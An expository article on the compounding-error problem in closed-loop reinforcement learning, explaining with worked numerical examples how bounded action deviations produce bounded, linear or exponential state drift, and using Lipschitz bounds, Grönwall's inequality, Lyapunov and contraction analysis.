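# How small action errors grow into large state drift in closed-loop reinforcement learning

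## How can a small change in each action lead to a very different state?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards how to act in an environment. A trained agent usually works in a closed loop, where each action changes the state of the environment and the agent observes the new state to choose its next action. Examples include a robot arm reaching for a cup and a program balancing a pole in a simulator.

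The loop lets an agent correct its mistakes, but it can also magnify them. Suppose every action is slightly wrong, by an amount nobody would notice at any single step. The first action leaves the state slightly off. The agent chooses its next action for that state and adds another small error, which shifts the state again. After a hundred steps, the agent may be very close to where it would have been without the errors, or far away. Researchers in robot learning call this growth of errors the compounding error problem. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) describes how small errors may add together over time and force the learner off course.

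### States, actions and policies

The state x(t) is a list of numbers that describes the system at time step t in enough detail that nothing more about the past affects what happens next. The action u(t) is what the agent does at that step. In MuJoCo, a physics simulator widely used by robot-learning researchers, the state consists of the time, the positions, the velocities and the internal activations of actuators such as cylinders or muscles (MuJoCo documentation, *Simulation*). The control consists of the signals to the actuators and any forces that the user applies directly.

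A policy, π, is the rule that turns a state into an action, so u(t) = π(x(t)). The dynamics, f, turn the current state and action into the next state:

x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t))

The dynamics are deterministic if the same state and action always lead to the same next state. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions produced by running the policy, and the horizon is the number of steps the agent acts for. Substituting the policy π into the dynamics f gives one step of the closed loop, x(t+1) = f(x(t), π(x(t))).

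In an open loop, by contrast, the agent executes its actions without observing the state. Many current robot policies combine open and closed loops. They observe the state once, plan a short sequence of actions (an "action chunk"), and execute the whole sequence before observing again. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) analyses this practice in detail.

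The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest factor by which the function can stretch the distance between two inputs. If a policy has Lipschitz constant 3, two states 0.01 apart receive actions at most 0.03 apart. A policy that pushes left whenever x is below zero and right whenever x is above zero has no Lipschitz constant, because it gives opposite actions to states that are arbitrarily close together.

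### Where small action deviations come from

An action deviation is the difference between the action taken at one step and the action a reference policy would take in the same state. The reference is what the designer intended to run, such as the policy with perfect sensors or the human expert a robot imitates. Small deviations have at least five sources.

- **Perturbed observations.** A sensor reports the state a little wrongly, or an attacker alters the reading, and the policy picks the action that suits the wrong state.
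- **A learned copy.** A policy that learns to imitate another one matches it only approximately.
- **Rounded actions.** A model that outputs discrete symbols has to round every continuous action to one of a finite set of values.
- **Actuator noise.** The motor does something other than what the policy commanded, because of friction, play in the gears, flexing joints or errors in compensating for gravity, the four effects that Lee, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Taming VLAs under Robot Execution Errors*, simulate.
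- **Numerical differences.** Floating-point sums depend on the order of addition, so, as *DiFR* (2025) notes for language models, the same network can give slightly different outputs on different hardware or with a different batch size.

The rest of the analysis depends on whether the deviation can be bounded. Rounding error is easy to bound, at least in the simple case. Cao and Xie (2026), in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, distinguish plain binning, where the rounding error stays below a fixed ε for every possible action, from learned codebooks, where they assume only that the error is small on average along the expert's trajectories. A learned codebook may therefore round badly in states the expert never visits. Cao and Xie add that rounding error remains even when the policy fits its training data perfectly, and that more data does not remove it.

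The policy's Lipschitz constant limits how much an observation error can change the action. With a constant of 0.7, a sensor error of 0.01 changes the action by at most 0.007. Only some mechanical errors have a fixed limit. In the model of Lee and colleagues, play in a gear can displace a joint by at most half the width of the gap, and the exact amount depends on how the joint moved before. *RobustVLA* (2025), a paper on the robustness of robot models that take in images and language, represents actuator wear as a constant offset on every action and sensorimotor noise as uniform or Gaussian noise. Gaussian noise has no maximum, so any limit on it holds only with some probability.

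Even numerical differences, the smallest kind, may cause a simulation to diverge. *Reproducibility and Determinism*, from the documentation of the robot-learning framework Isaac Lab, warns that changing simulation parameters while the graphics processor is busy can reorder its operations and alter the least significant bits of the output. Over thousands of environments and frames, these changes "may lead to divergent execution".

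### One plant, two controllers

Control engineers call the system under control the plant. The simplest plant that shows the whole problem has a single number as its state:

x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t)

x is like the lean of a pole. Without control (u = 0), the lean grows by a fifth at every step, so the controller has to push back.

We compare two policies, a strong controller and a weak one. The strong controller uses u = −0.7x, so one closed-loop step takes x to 1.2x − 0.7x = 0.5x. The weak controller uses u = −0.15x, so one step takes x to 1.05x. The multipliers 0.5 and 1.05 are called loop factors. A loop factor is how much one closed-loop step multiplies an existing state difference, before any new action deviation is added.

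Suppose both systems start at x = 0 and we add 0.01 to every action, a constant offset like one a worn motor might produce. Without the offset, both would stay at 0. Drift is the distance between the states reached with and without the deviations at the same time step, so here it equals the size of x.

| Step | Drift, strong controller (loop factor 0.5) | Drift, weak controller (loop factor 1.05) |
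|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 2 | 0.015 | 0.021 |
| 5 | 0.019 | 0.055 |
| 10 | 0.020 | 0.126 |
| 20 | 0.020 | 0.331 |
| 50 | 0.020 | 2.09 |
| 100 | 0.020 | 26.1 |

The strong controller never drifts beyond 0.02, because at that point the loop halves the drift to 0.01 and the next deviation brings it back up to 0.02. The weak controller's drift has no such limit. Each step enlarges the accumulated drift by 5% and then adds another 0.01. After 20 steps the drift could still seem tolerable, but by step 100 it is 2,610 times the size of a single deviation.

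More precise actions help the weak controller only a little. If the deviation is cut to a tenth, 0.001, the drift still reaches 26, about 47 steps later. Without feedback, the plant multiplies drift by 1.2 at each step, and the original offset of 0.01 would push it past four million in 100 steps. The weak controller therefore slows the drift, but its corrections are too small to stop the growth.

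### New deviation and ordinary response

At step 99, the actions in the two weak-controller runs, one with the offset and one without, differ by 3.72, although the offset never moved an action more than 0.01 from the controller's output for the current state. The drifted state is about 24.8 by then, so the controller outputs −0.15 × 24.8, or about −3.73, and the offset makes the action −3.72. The undisturbed run is at state 0, where its action is 0.

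The reason is that an action difference between two runs has two parts. Write x and u for the undisturbed run, x′ and u′ for the drifted one, and δ for the action deviation. Then:

u′(t) − u(t) = δ(t) + [π(x′(t)) − π(x(t))]

The term δ(t) is the new deviation at the current state. The bracket is the policy's ordinary response to already being in a different state, and it includes no new error. Simchowitz and colleagues separate the two in the same way by writing the closed loop as f(x, π(x) + u), where u is any input added to the policy's action in state x.

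A controller recovers from drift by responding to it, so a large response is not in itself a bad sign. At a drift of 0.02, the strong controller's response of −0.014 more than cancels the offset of 0.01, leaving a total action difference of 0.004 in magnitude. The weak controller's response of −3.73 is also in the right direction, but holding the pole still at that lean would take −4.97.

The separation also shows that a ceiling on δ(t) is useful only if it holds in the drifted states, because those are the states the agent is in. Imitation learning often limits the deviation only along the expert's demonstrations. Zhang and colleagues distinguish the on-expert error, which compares the learned policy with the expert along the demonstrations, from the trajectory error, which compares where the two end up when each runs on its own. An engineer can make the on-expert error very small without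 checking any state off the expert's path.

To isolate the response, one can disturb a system once and add no further disturbances. Young and Pugeault (2024) did this with trained agents in deterministic simulations in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In a walking task, they changed the starting angle of the simulated figure's torso by 0.0005 degrees in either direction. The runs diverged markedly after about 50 steps, and their total rewards varied considerably. But trajectories from slightly different starts converged again when agents trained with the same algorithm steered a point mass or balanced a pole on a cart. Both outcomes of the toy example therefore also occur with trained neural-network policies.

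*Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (Goyal, 2026) applied a similar test to robot manipulation, disturbing an action instead of the starting state. Goyal nudged one action by roughly the policy's usual prediction error, let the policy replan at every later step, and tracked the distance between this run and an undisturbed one. Because these policies involve chance, both runs used the same random draws so that luck alone would not separate them. A state counted as stable if the fitted trend showed the distance at least halving over 24 steps, and as unstable if it showed the distance at least doubling, provided that the direction was statistically clear. The weak controller above, which multiplies a difference by about 3.2 over 24 steps, would count as unstable. Ten of the twelve tasks had a trained policy to test this way. Each had between 3 and 88 clearly stable states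 and hundreds that were not clearly stable.

This result comes from a single-author preprint that used only simulation, and most of the states showed no clear growth or shrinkage. Goyal also found a limit to the analogy with the toy plant. The pole's lean in the one-line equation can grow forever, but the geometry of a real task limits how far apart two runs can get. When he replayed fixed actions after the nudge, the gap between runs typically grew fast in the first few steps and then levelled off. On a simple lifting task, 70 per cent of the demonstration states looked unstable over 8 steps, but only 21 per cent did over 24.

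Tasks differ in how much action error they tolerate. In *Beyond Reconstruction*, Chen, Ji and colleagues (2026) added increasing noise to the actions of one type of trained policy on three simulated manipulation tasks. Success on Can and Square began to fall at relatively small errors, while success on Lift held up under much larger ones.

### What a bound on every action leaves open

Engineers can often guarantee that no action is off by more than a fixed amount. Rounding guarantees this by construction. For neural networks, action certificates prove that a bounded disturbance of one observation leaves the action unchanged or within a stated bound. Both controllers in the table keep the action error within 0.01 at every step, yet after 100 steps one has drifted by 0.02 and the other by 26. What does a bound on every action error imply about the states that the agent reaches?

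The size of the action error alone determines only the first step of drift. After that, drift depends on how the dynamics and the policy together act on a difference that already exists. In the toy plant, a single loop factor describes this effect, but for a walking robot we aren't given that factor. Assuming only that the dynamics and the policy each have a Lipschitz constant is enough to derive a general upper bound on how drift grows, though the bound is often very pessimistic.

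## How large can the drift become if the dynamics are only known to be Lipschitz?

Suppose we know only three numbers about a system. Lx is the largest factor by which one step can multiply the distance between two states that receive the same action. Lu is the largest possible ratio of the distance between two next states to the distance between the actions that produced them, when both actions are taken from the same state. Lπ is the Lipschitz constant of the policy. For the toy plant with the strong controller, Lx is 1.2, Lu is 1 and Lπ is 0.7.

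The designer has some control over Lπ. Curi, Berkenkamp and Krause (2020) point out in *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning through Optimistic Policy Search and Planning* that the designer can choose the policy class, and that neural networks with Lipschitz-continuous activation functions are Lipschitz continuous. Lx and Lu depend on the environment, so theorists usually assume they exist.

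### From one step to many

Write e(t) for the drift after t steps, and δ for the largest action deviation in any state that the disturbed run visits. With u′ and u as the actions of the disturbed and undisturbed runs, the Lipschitz constants of the dynamics give

e(t+1) ≤ Lx·e(t) + Lu·‖u′(t) − u(t)‖

where the double bars denote the length of a vector. The new deviation contributes at most δ to the action difference, and the policy's ordinary response at most Lπ·e(t), which gives the recursion

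e(t+1) ≤ (Lx + Lu·Lπ)·e(t) + Lu·δ

Call the sum in brackets L. It is an upper limit on the loop factor, and the true loop factor may be much smaller. If both runs start in the same state, e(0) is zero, and applying the recursion repeatedly gives

e(1) ≤ Lu·δ

e(2) ≤ Lu·δ·(1 + L)

e(T) ≤ Lu·δ·(1 + L + L² + … + L^(T−1))

The geometric sum in the last line equals T when L is 1, and (L^T − 1)/(L − 1) otherwise. If the runs start a distance e(0) apart, the bound has an extra term L^T·e(0).

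Each term in the sum corresponds to one action deviation. The first deviation passes through T − 1 further steps of the loop, and the last passes through none. With L = 1.05 and 100 steps, the bound multiplies the first deviation by 125 and the last by 1, and the first 14 deviations make up about half of the total, so precision matters most in the early actions. With L = 0.9 over the same 100 steps, the bound multiplies the first deviation by about 0.00003, so only recent deviations matter.

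### Bounded, linear and exponential growth

The value of L decides how the bound depends on the horizon.

- **L below 1.** The sum never exceeds 1/(1 − L), so the drift stays below Lu·δ/(1 − L) however long the agent acts.
- **L equal to 1.** The bound is T·Lu·δ, which grows in proportion to the horizon.
- **L above 1.** The bound grows exponentially, like L^T.

This table gives the bound for Lu = 1 and δ = 0.01.

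| Steps | L = 0.9 | L = 1 | L = 1.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.065 | 0.10 | 0.126 |
| 50 | 0.099 | 0.50 | 2.09 |
| 100 | 0.100 | 1.0 | 26.1 |
| 200 | 0.100 | 2.0 | 3,458 |

How precise the actions must be to keep the drift below 0.1 depends on L and the horizon. With L = 0.9, deviations of 0.01 are small enough for any horizon. With L = 1, the largest allowable deviation is 0.001 for 100 steps and 0.0005 for 200. With L = 1.05, it is about 0.00004 for 100 steps and 0.0000003 for 200, so doubling the horizon requires actions more than a hundred times as precise.

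Drift typically grows linearly when a vehicle's position is the running sum of its velocity commands. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) simulates a car for 50 steps, where each new position is the current position plus 0.1 times the control. Here Lx is 1 and Lu is 0.1. The car follows a fixed plan without feedback, so there is no policy term. Changing every control by at most δ can move the car by at most 50 × 0.1 × δ = 5δ.

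*Exploration Behavior of Untrained Policies* (2025) has the same threshold in a different problem. It bounds the distance between an untrained policy's path and a straight line, and the bound grows linearly with the horizon at a Lipschitz constant of 1 and exponentially above it. The paper also uses the linear bound for constants below 1, which is valid but loose over long horizons. For L = 0.9 and 1,000 steps, the linear bound in our example would be 10, while the geometric sum gives 0.1.

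### Some systems drift exactly this far

Could a cleverer proof produce a smaller bound from the same three constants? It could not, because there is a system that reaches the bound. Take the scalar system

x(t+1) = Lx·x(t) + Lu·u(t), with u(t) = Lπ·x(t)

where all three constants are positive. The policy pushes in the direction in which the state already leans. One closed-loop step multiplies any difference by exactly Lx + Lu·Lπ. If every action is also too large by exactly δ, every inequality in the derivation becomes an equality. With Lx = 1, Lu = 1 and Lπ = 0.05, the drift after 100 steps is 26.1, as in the table.

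A smaller bound therefore requires an assumption that rules out this system, such as the policy pushing against the lean.

### Grönwall's inequality

Many physical systems change continuously, so their models specify a rate of change, dx/dt = F(x, u). Let Kx and Ku be the Lipschitz constants of F in the state and the action. The argument above then limits the growth rate of the drift:

de/dt ≤ β·e + Ku·δ, where β = Kx + Ku·Lπ

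Grönwall's inequality turns a limit on a growth rate into a limit on the quantity itself. To prove it in this case, multiply both sides by exp(−βt) and move the term with β to the left. The left side is now the derivative of exp(−βt)·e(t), and it is at most Ku·δ·exp(−βt). Integrating from 0 to t and multiplying by exp(βt) gives, for a drift that starts at zero,

e(t) ≤ (Ku·δ/β)·(exp(βt) − 1)

This bound is the continuous version of the geometric sum. Over a short time step h, the state changes by roughly h·F(x, u), so Lx is about 1 + h·Kx, Lu is about h·Ku, and L is about 1 + h·β. Substituting these into the discrete bound gives (Ku·δ/β)·((1 + hβ)^(t/h) − 1). As h shrinks, (1 + hβ)^(t/h) approaches exp(βt), so the discrete bound approaches the continuous one.

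For example, suppose β is 1 per second, Ku is 20, δ is 0.01, and the agent acts for five seconds. With a time step of 0.05 seconds, L is 1.05 and the bound after 100 steps is 26.1. With a time step of 0.01 seconds, L is 1.01 and the bound after 500 steps is 28.8. Grönwall's inequality gives 29.5. So even when L is close to 1, we can't judge how fast the bound grows without knowing how long a step lasts.

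In discrete time L can be below 1, which keeps the drift bounded. In continuous time β cannot be negative, because Kx, Ku and Lπ are never negative, so the bound on the drift keeps growing with time even when the closed loop pulls nearby states together.

*Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment* (2026) bounds how far the state can move from its value at the last interaction, and its proof loses the bounded regime in the same way. The proof replaces the growth rate λ, which is negative if the loop pulls the state back, with its absolute value before applying Grönwall's inequality. If λ is −1 per second and a constant push moves the state by one unit per second, the state can move at most 0.99 units in five seconds, but using the absolute value raises the bound to 147. Over a tenth of a second the two bounds are 0.095 and 0.105, so the replacement loosens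 the bound only slightly when interactions are frequent.

### Why the bound is usually too large

A Lipschitz constant bounds the size of the policy's response but not its direction, so the sum Lx + Lu·Lπ counts a correction that cancels growth as if it added to it. To see how much this loosens the bound, we apply it to the toy plant, again with 100 steps and an offset of 0.01.

| Controller | True loop factor | L | True drift | Bound on drift |
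|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (u = 0) | 1.2 | 1.2 | 4.1 million | 4.1 million |
| Weak (u = −0.15x) | 1.05 | 1.35 | 26.1 | 3 × 10¹¹ |
| Strong (u = −0.7x) | 0.5 | 1.9 | 0.02 | 8 × 10²⁵ |

The bound ranks the controllers in the wrong order, with better controllers getting worse bounds and no control getting the best one. Tuning the controller doesn't help, since L can never be less than Lx, which is 1.2 here. The bound can show that drift stays limited only if the plant already shrinks differences between states under a fixed action and the policy's actions change little enough with the state to preserve this.

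One remedy is to treat the whole closed-loop step, from x to f(x, π(x)), as a single function and use its Lipschitz constant. For the strong controller that constant is 0.5, and the bound of 0.02 is exact. Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025) use this closed-loop constant in *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* and note that it is at most Lf(1 + Lπ), where Lf is the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics in the state and action together. In their norm, Lf is 2.2 for the toy plant, so the formula gives 3.74, although the true constant is 0.5. The formula is convenient because it needs no knowledge of how the policy and the dynamics interact, but that knowledge is needed to show that the controller works.

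Even a closed-loop Lipschitz constant is a worst case over all states. Suppose the loop multiplies differences by 1.05 almost everywhere and by 3 in one small region, where the agent spends two of 100 steps. An initial difference grows about 1,070-fold, but the global constant is 3, so the bound allows growth by a factor of 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷. A constant that holds only near the trajectory gives a much tighter bound, but using it requires a separate argument that the drifted state stays near the trajectory.

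Systems with several state variables also stretch some directions and shrink others. Suppose the loop multiplies one coordinate by 1.05 and another by 0.5 at each step. Its Lipschitz constant is 1.05, so the bound after 100 steps is 26.1, but if the action deviations affect only the second coordinate, the drift never exceeds 0.02. The bound assumes that every deviation points in the worst direction and that none cancel. At L = 1, a constant offset of 0.01 produces a drift of 1.0 after 100 steps, while independent deviations of plus or minus 0.01 with equal probability would typically produce a drift of about 0.1.

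The bound also depends on how we measure distance. Consider a loop with two coordinates, both in metres:

x₁(t+1) = 0.5x₁(t) + x₂(t)

x₂(t+1) = 0.5x₂(t)

Every difference between two runs eventually fades, because the difference in x₂ halves at each step and so adds less and less to the difference in x₁. But in ordinary Euclidean distance the Lipschitz constant of this loop is 1.21, because a difference in x₂ initially increases the difference in x₁. If a constant deviation shifts the state by 0.01 at each step, the bound after 100 steps is about seven million metres, while the true drift stays below 0.05 metres. If we record x₂ in tenths of a metre, the constant falls to 0.55 and the bound stays below a fixed limit at every horizon. This changes only the measure of distance, not the system, and choosing that measure well is a standard way to prove stability.

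### What reinforcement learning theory does with the bounds

In model-based reinforcement learning, the agent learns a model of the dynamics and plans with it. The planned and real trajectories start in the same state and separate as the model's errors accumulate. Curi and colleagues study an optimistic version, where the agent plans as if the most favourable model consistent with its data were true. They bound the regret, which is the total return the agent loses over all episodes compared with the best policy.

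Their regret bound contains the factor (Lσ·c)^N, where Lσ is the Lipschitz constant of the model's uncertainty estimate, c sets the width of its confidence intervals and N is the horizon. If Lσ·c is 2 and N is 100, this factor is about 10³⁰. The exponent N is the same in every episode, so for Gaussian processes, a common kind of model, the regret still grows more slowly than the number of episodes, and average performance approaches the optimum. But the bound is too large to give a useful estimate of how many episodes that takes. In simulated robot tasks, the algorithm performed far better than the factor would suggest, matching or beating the alternatives it was compared with.

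Curi and colleagues can remove the N-th power if the value function is Lipschitz and they know in advance how strongly a change of state can affect the return. In *Algorithmic Framework for Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantees* (2018), Luo, Xu and colleagues call the Lipschitz condition a strong assumption that not every environment satisfies.

Prajapat and colleagues apply the same geometric sum to a robot that learns its own dynamics while staying safe. They also define a second sum that replaces L with L + Lw, where Lw is the Lipschitz constant of the model's uncertainty along the closed loop. The extra term is needed because the model may be less accurate at the drifted state, so drift can increase the next error as well as carry the old one forward.

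Grönwall's inequality gives the corresponding bound in continuous time. *Unrolled gradients in disguise* (2026) uses it to compare a true system with a learned model of it. Because the proof measures the model's error along the true trajectory, the growth rate in the bound is the learned model's Lipschitz constant, which the designer can control. The true system's constant, which may be larger, does not enter the bound.

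Cheng, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Higher-Order Action Supervision Makes A Strong Policy Class*, use this kind of argument for a policy that imitates an expert. They have data only for states the expert visited, so they measure the policy error there. Their proof then needs another constant, Le, which limits how quickly that error changes between the expert's state and the drifted one. The growth rate becomes

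β = Kx + Ku·(Lπ + Le)

where Lπ now refers to the expert. The sum in brackets is an upper limit on how steep the learned policy can be between the two trajectories. A policy that matches the expert perfectly on the expert's own path has no drift at all if it starts there, according to this bound. With any small error on the path, a large Le makes the bound grow quickly.

Cheng and colleagues propose training the policy to match both the expert's actions and how they change over time. This gives a tighter bound on the error along the expert's path, but the exponential factor remains because Kx, Ku and Lπ are unchanged. The extra training signal also covers only the direction in which the expert was moving, whereas Le has to hold in whatever direction the policy drifts.

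The exponential factor also matters for long-term reward. Cho and Kim (2024), in *On the Stability of Lipschitz Continuous Control Problems*, discount future rewards at a rate γ per unit of time. If two trajectories start close together and change their actions in the same way, Grönwall's inequality implies that the distance between them grows at most like exp(γ₀t), where γ₀ is the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics. The total effect on reward is guaranteed to be finite if γ > γ₀, because the discount factor then shrinks faster than the distance can grow.

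This condition is demanding. If γ₀ is 1 per second, a reward five seconds away must count for less than 0.7 per cent of an immediate one. An agent that takes 20 steps per second with a discount factor of 0.99 per step has a discount rate of only 0.2 per second, so the result doesn't apply to it. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the true return may still vary smoothly when it fails.

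Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues turn the bound into a safety margin. In their car simulation, a pedestrian reacts to the car, so every new plan for the car changes what the pedestrian does. They run the current plan 1,000 times to estimate a radius around the pedestrian's predicted path that should contain the real path at least 90 per cent of the time. For the next plan, they enlarge the radius by β_T times the largest change in any control, where β_T is a constant that depends on the horizon and on the Lipschitz constants of the car and the pedestrian.

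In the simulation, the radius settled near 0.78 and contained the pedestrian's path at the required rate. Recalculating the radius after each plan but leaving out the margin reduced the share of paths inside it to nearly zero in the early rounds. In a second experiment with quadcopters, all four methods kept every test run safe, including the one that left out only the margin. The paper's explanation is that the other quadcopters had learned to avoid collisions, so a new plan changed their behaviour very little. The paper also allows β_T to be estimated from data, although its theoretical guarantees rely on the worst-case constant.

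## When do the dynamics absorb action errors instead of amplifying them?

To prove that a controller cancels drift, we need a quantity that shrinks at every closed-loop step and accounts for the direction of the controller's response, which a Lipschitz constant doesn't capture. Ordinary distance works for some systems, but for most we have to construct a suitable quantity.

### Lyapunov functions

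A Lyapunov function V gives every state a number that behaves like energy. It is zero at the state where the system should settle, positive everywhere else, and falls along every undisturbed run. Suppose that V shrinks to at most a fraction ρ of its value at each step, with ρ below 1, and that an action deviation w can add at most c times its own size:

V(x(t+1)) ≤ ρ·V(x(t)) + c·‖w(t)‖

If no deviation exceeds δ, applying this inequality repeatedly gives

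V(x(t)) ≤ ρ^t·V(x(0)) + c·δ/(1 − ρ)

The first term decays to zero, and the second is the same at every horizon. If V lies between a‖x‖ and b‖x‖ for some positive constants a and b, the state ends up within cδ/(a(1 − ρ)) of its target. For the strong controller of the toy plant, V can be ‖x‖, with ρ = 0.5 and c = 1, and the bound equals the true limit of 0.02. The weak controller has no Lyapunov function, because its loop moves the state away from zero even without deviations.

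A policy can earn a high reward and still amplify action errors. *Learning Lipschitz Feedback Policies from Expert Demonstrations* (Al Makdah, Krishnan and Pasqualetti, 2021) proves that a policy minimising a discounted sum of costs stabilises the system if the discount factor is above a threshold. Suppose the cost of each step in the toy plant is 0.1x² + u². With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, the optimal policy has a loop factor of 0.77. With a discount factor of 0.5, the optimal policy is u = −0.144x, almost the same as the weak controller, and its loop factor is 1.06. The agent lets the pole fall because most of the cost of falling comes later and is heavily discounted.

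### Distance to a point and distance between runs

Input-to-state stability generalises the bound above. A system has this property if

‖x(t)‖ ≤ β(‖x(0)‖, t) + γ(largest ‖w‖ so far)

where β grows with the starting distance and fades to zero over time, and γ is zero for zero deviation and grows with it. *Remarks on input to state stability of perturbed gradient flows* (2021) gives the discrete-time definition and notes that a system has the property exactly when it has a matching Lyapunov function.

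Here x is measured from a fixed resting point, whereas drift is the distance between two runs. The undisturbed run may be far from any resting point. We can still bound drift by adding the two runs' distances from that point, but the bound is loose early on. If both runs start at a distance of 1, the bound starts at 2 or more, even if the deviations are zero and the runs are identical.

Al Makdah and colleagues take the smallest of several bounds on the drift. One is the geometric sum with the closed loop's Lipschitz constant, which starts at zero but later grows exponentially. Another comes from stability and starts large but later levels off. Suppose the Lipschitz constant is 1.2, the stable rate is 0.9, the runs start at a distance of 1 from the target, and each deviation moves the next state by at most 0.01.

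| Step | Lipschitz bound | Stability bound |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.074 | 1.22 |
| 14 | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| 50 | 455 | 0.11 |

The smaller of the two bounds never exceeds about 0.53 and eventually approaches 0.1. Taking the smaller bound is much better than using either one alone, but still worse than bounding the distance between runs directly.

Incremental input-to-state stability provides the direct bound. *A Small-Gain Theorem with Applications to Input/Output Systems* defines it for every pair of starting states and every pair of input sequences:

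‖x(t) − x′(t)‖ ≤ β(‖x(0) − x′(0)‖, t) + γ(largest ‖u − u′‖ so far)

If the two runs start in the same state, the first term is zero and the drift is at most γ(δ). The same paper treats the two runs as a single system made of two copies. *Non-conservative discrete-time ISS small-gain conditions for closed sets* (2016) uses this idea to reduce incremental stability to ordinary stability of the set where the two copies have equal states. A Lyapunov function V(x, x′) that is zero when the states are equal can then prove incremental stability.

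If the origin is a resting point, the incremental property implies the ordinary one under mild conditions on the measure of distance, as *Backstepping controller synthesis and characterizations of incremental stability* (2012) notes. The converse fails. Tsukamoto, Chung and Slotine (2021), in *Contraction Theory for Nonlinear Stability Analysis and Learning-based Control*, discuss this system:

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + x₁x₂

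dx₂/dt = −x₂ − x₁²

From every starting state, the distance to the origin shrinks like exp(−t). Suppose one run starts at (0, 10) and another starts at the same x₂ but with x₁ very slightly different from zero. While x₂ is large, the term x₁x₂ pushes the runs apart, and their separation grows about 810-fold in 2.3 seconds before it shrinks. From (0, 3) it grows only 2.5-fold. Both runs converge to the origin, but we can make this temporary growth as large as we like by starting far enough out.

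Runs can also approach each other without converging to a fixed point. Tsukamoto and colleagues give the example dx/dt = −x + exp(t), where the distance between any two runs shrinks like exp(−t) while both grow without bound. This is the useful kind of stability for an agent that follows a moving target, because the reference run never comes to rest.

### The exponential form

The general definition leaves open the shape of γ, which determines how drift scales with action error. Near zero, the loop x(t+1) = x(t) − x(t)³ + w(t) is incrementally input-to-state stable, so the drift is bounded, but its correction becomes very weak when x is small. A constant deviation of 0.001 moves the state to 0.1, where the cubic term balances it. Reducing the drift to 0.01 requires reducing the deviation to one millionth, so ten times less drift requires actions a thousand times as precise.

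Simchowitz and colleagues use a stronger, exponential form, with constants C ≥ 1 and ρ between 0 and 1. Counting time from step 1, it requires

‖x(t+1) − x′(t+1)‖ ≤ C·ρ^t·‖x(1) − x′(1)‖ + Σ C·ρ^(t−k)·‖u(k) − u′(k)‖

where the sum runs over the steps k from 1 to t. For a closed loop, the policy's own action is already part of the dynamics, so the undisturbed run has u = 0 and the other has u′ equal to the action deviations. If both start together and no deviation exceeds δ, the sum gives

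drift ≤ C·δ·(1 + ρ + ρ² + …) ≤ C·δ/(1 − ρ)

at every horizon. With C = 5, ρ = 0.9 and δ = 0.01, the drift never exceeds 0.5. The constant C allows a difference to grow for a while before it fades, which a closed-loop Lipschitz constant below 1 would forbid. The strong controller needs no such allowance and satisfies the condition with C = 1 and ρ = 0.5.

Tsukamoto's example has no single C for the whole plane, because the temporary growth increases with distance from the origin. Al Makdah and colleagues have the same problem. They show that every pair of starting states has its own constant, but they have to assume that one constant covers all pairs in the region they study.

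Which loop has to be stable depends on where we can measure the deviations. If it is the reference policy's loop, the deviations must be small in the drifted states, as before. But we can also treat the reference run as a disturbed run of the other policy. Write π* for the reference and π̂ for the policy in use. In state x, the reference action is

π*(x) = π̂(x) + [π*(x) − π̂(x)]

so the reference run is what π̂ would produce with the bracket added at every step, and the bracket matters only in states on the reference path. If the loop of π̂ is itself stable, a small error on the demonstrations is therefore enough.

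Simchowitz and colleagues use this fact to bound costs. They assume that the cost of a step changes by at most one unit per unit change in state and action. The extra cost of running π̂ for the whole horizon is then at most C(2 + Lπ)/(1 − ρ) times the sum of its average errors on the expert's states, where Lπ is the Lipschitz constant of π̂. For C = 2, ρ = 0.9 and Lπ = 1, this factor is 60, however long the agent acts. The hard part is showing that the closed loop under π̂ is stable, since a close copy of a stabilising expert may not be stabilising itself.

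### Contraction and the choice of metric

A system is contracting if nearby trajectories approach each other exponentially in a suitable measure of distance. Davydov and Bullo (2024) credit Lohmiller and Slotine with the term "contraction analysis". Lohmiller and Slotine's 1998 method tracks infinitesimal differences between trajectories and lets the measure of distance vary with the state. *A Tutorial on Incremental Stability Analysis using Contraction Theory* (Jouffroy and Fossen, 2010) bases its approach on the 1998 method.

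Take two states separated by a tiny displacement v. After one closed-loop step, the displacement is J(x)v, where J(x) is the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of the map from x to f(x, π(x)). Each state also gets a positive definite matrix M(x), the metric, which defines the squared length of v as vᵀM(x)v. The loop contracts at rate ρ if, for every state x in the region and its successor x⁺,

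J(x)ᵀ·M(x⁺)·J(x) ⪯ ρ²·M(x)

The symbol ⪯ means that the left matrix gives every displacement a squared length no greater than the right matrix does. So each step shrinks every tiny displacement to at most ρ times its previous length, measured in the metric.

To get from tiny displacements to two runs a finite distance apart, we draw a path between their states. One closed-loop step maps this path to a new one, and every small piece of it shrinks, so its total length falls by the factor ρ. An action deviation then shifts one end and lengthens the path. Suppose the deviation moves the next state by at most δ in ordinary distance, and the eigenvalues of M always lie between m and m̄. The shift adds at most √m̄·δ to the length in the metric, and converting the result back to ordinary distance divides it by √m. For runs that start together, Tsukamoto and colleagues obtain

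drift ≤ √(m̄/m) · δ · (1 − ρ^T)/(1 − ρ)

The disturbed run therefore stays inside a tube of radius √(m̄/m)·δ/(1 − ρ) around the undisturbed one. The ratio m̄/m is a condition number, and its square root corresponds to C. A metric that weighs some directions much more heavily than others may be needed to prove contraction, but it widens the tube.

Contraction also removes the problem with Grönwall's inequality, where the growth rate β could not be negative. In continuous time, J is the Jacobian of the rate of change, and the condition is

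dM/dt + M·J + Jᵀ·M ⪯ −2α·M

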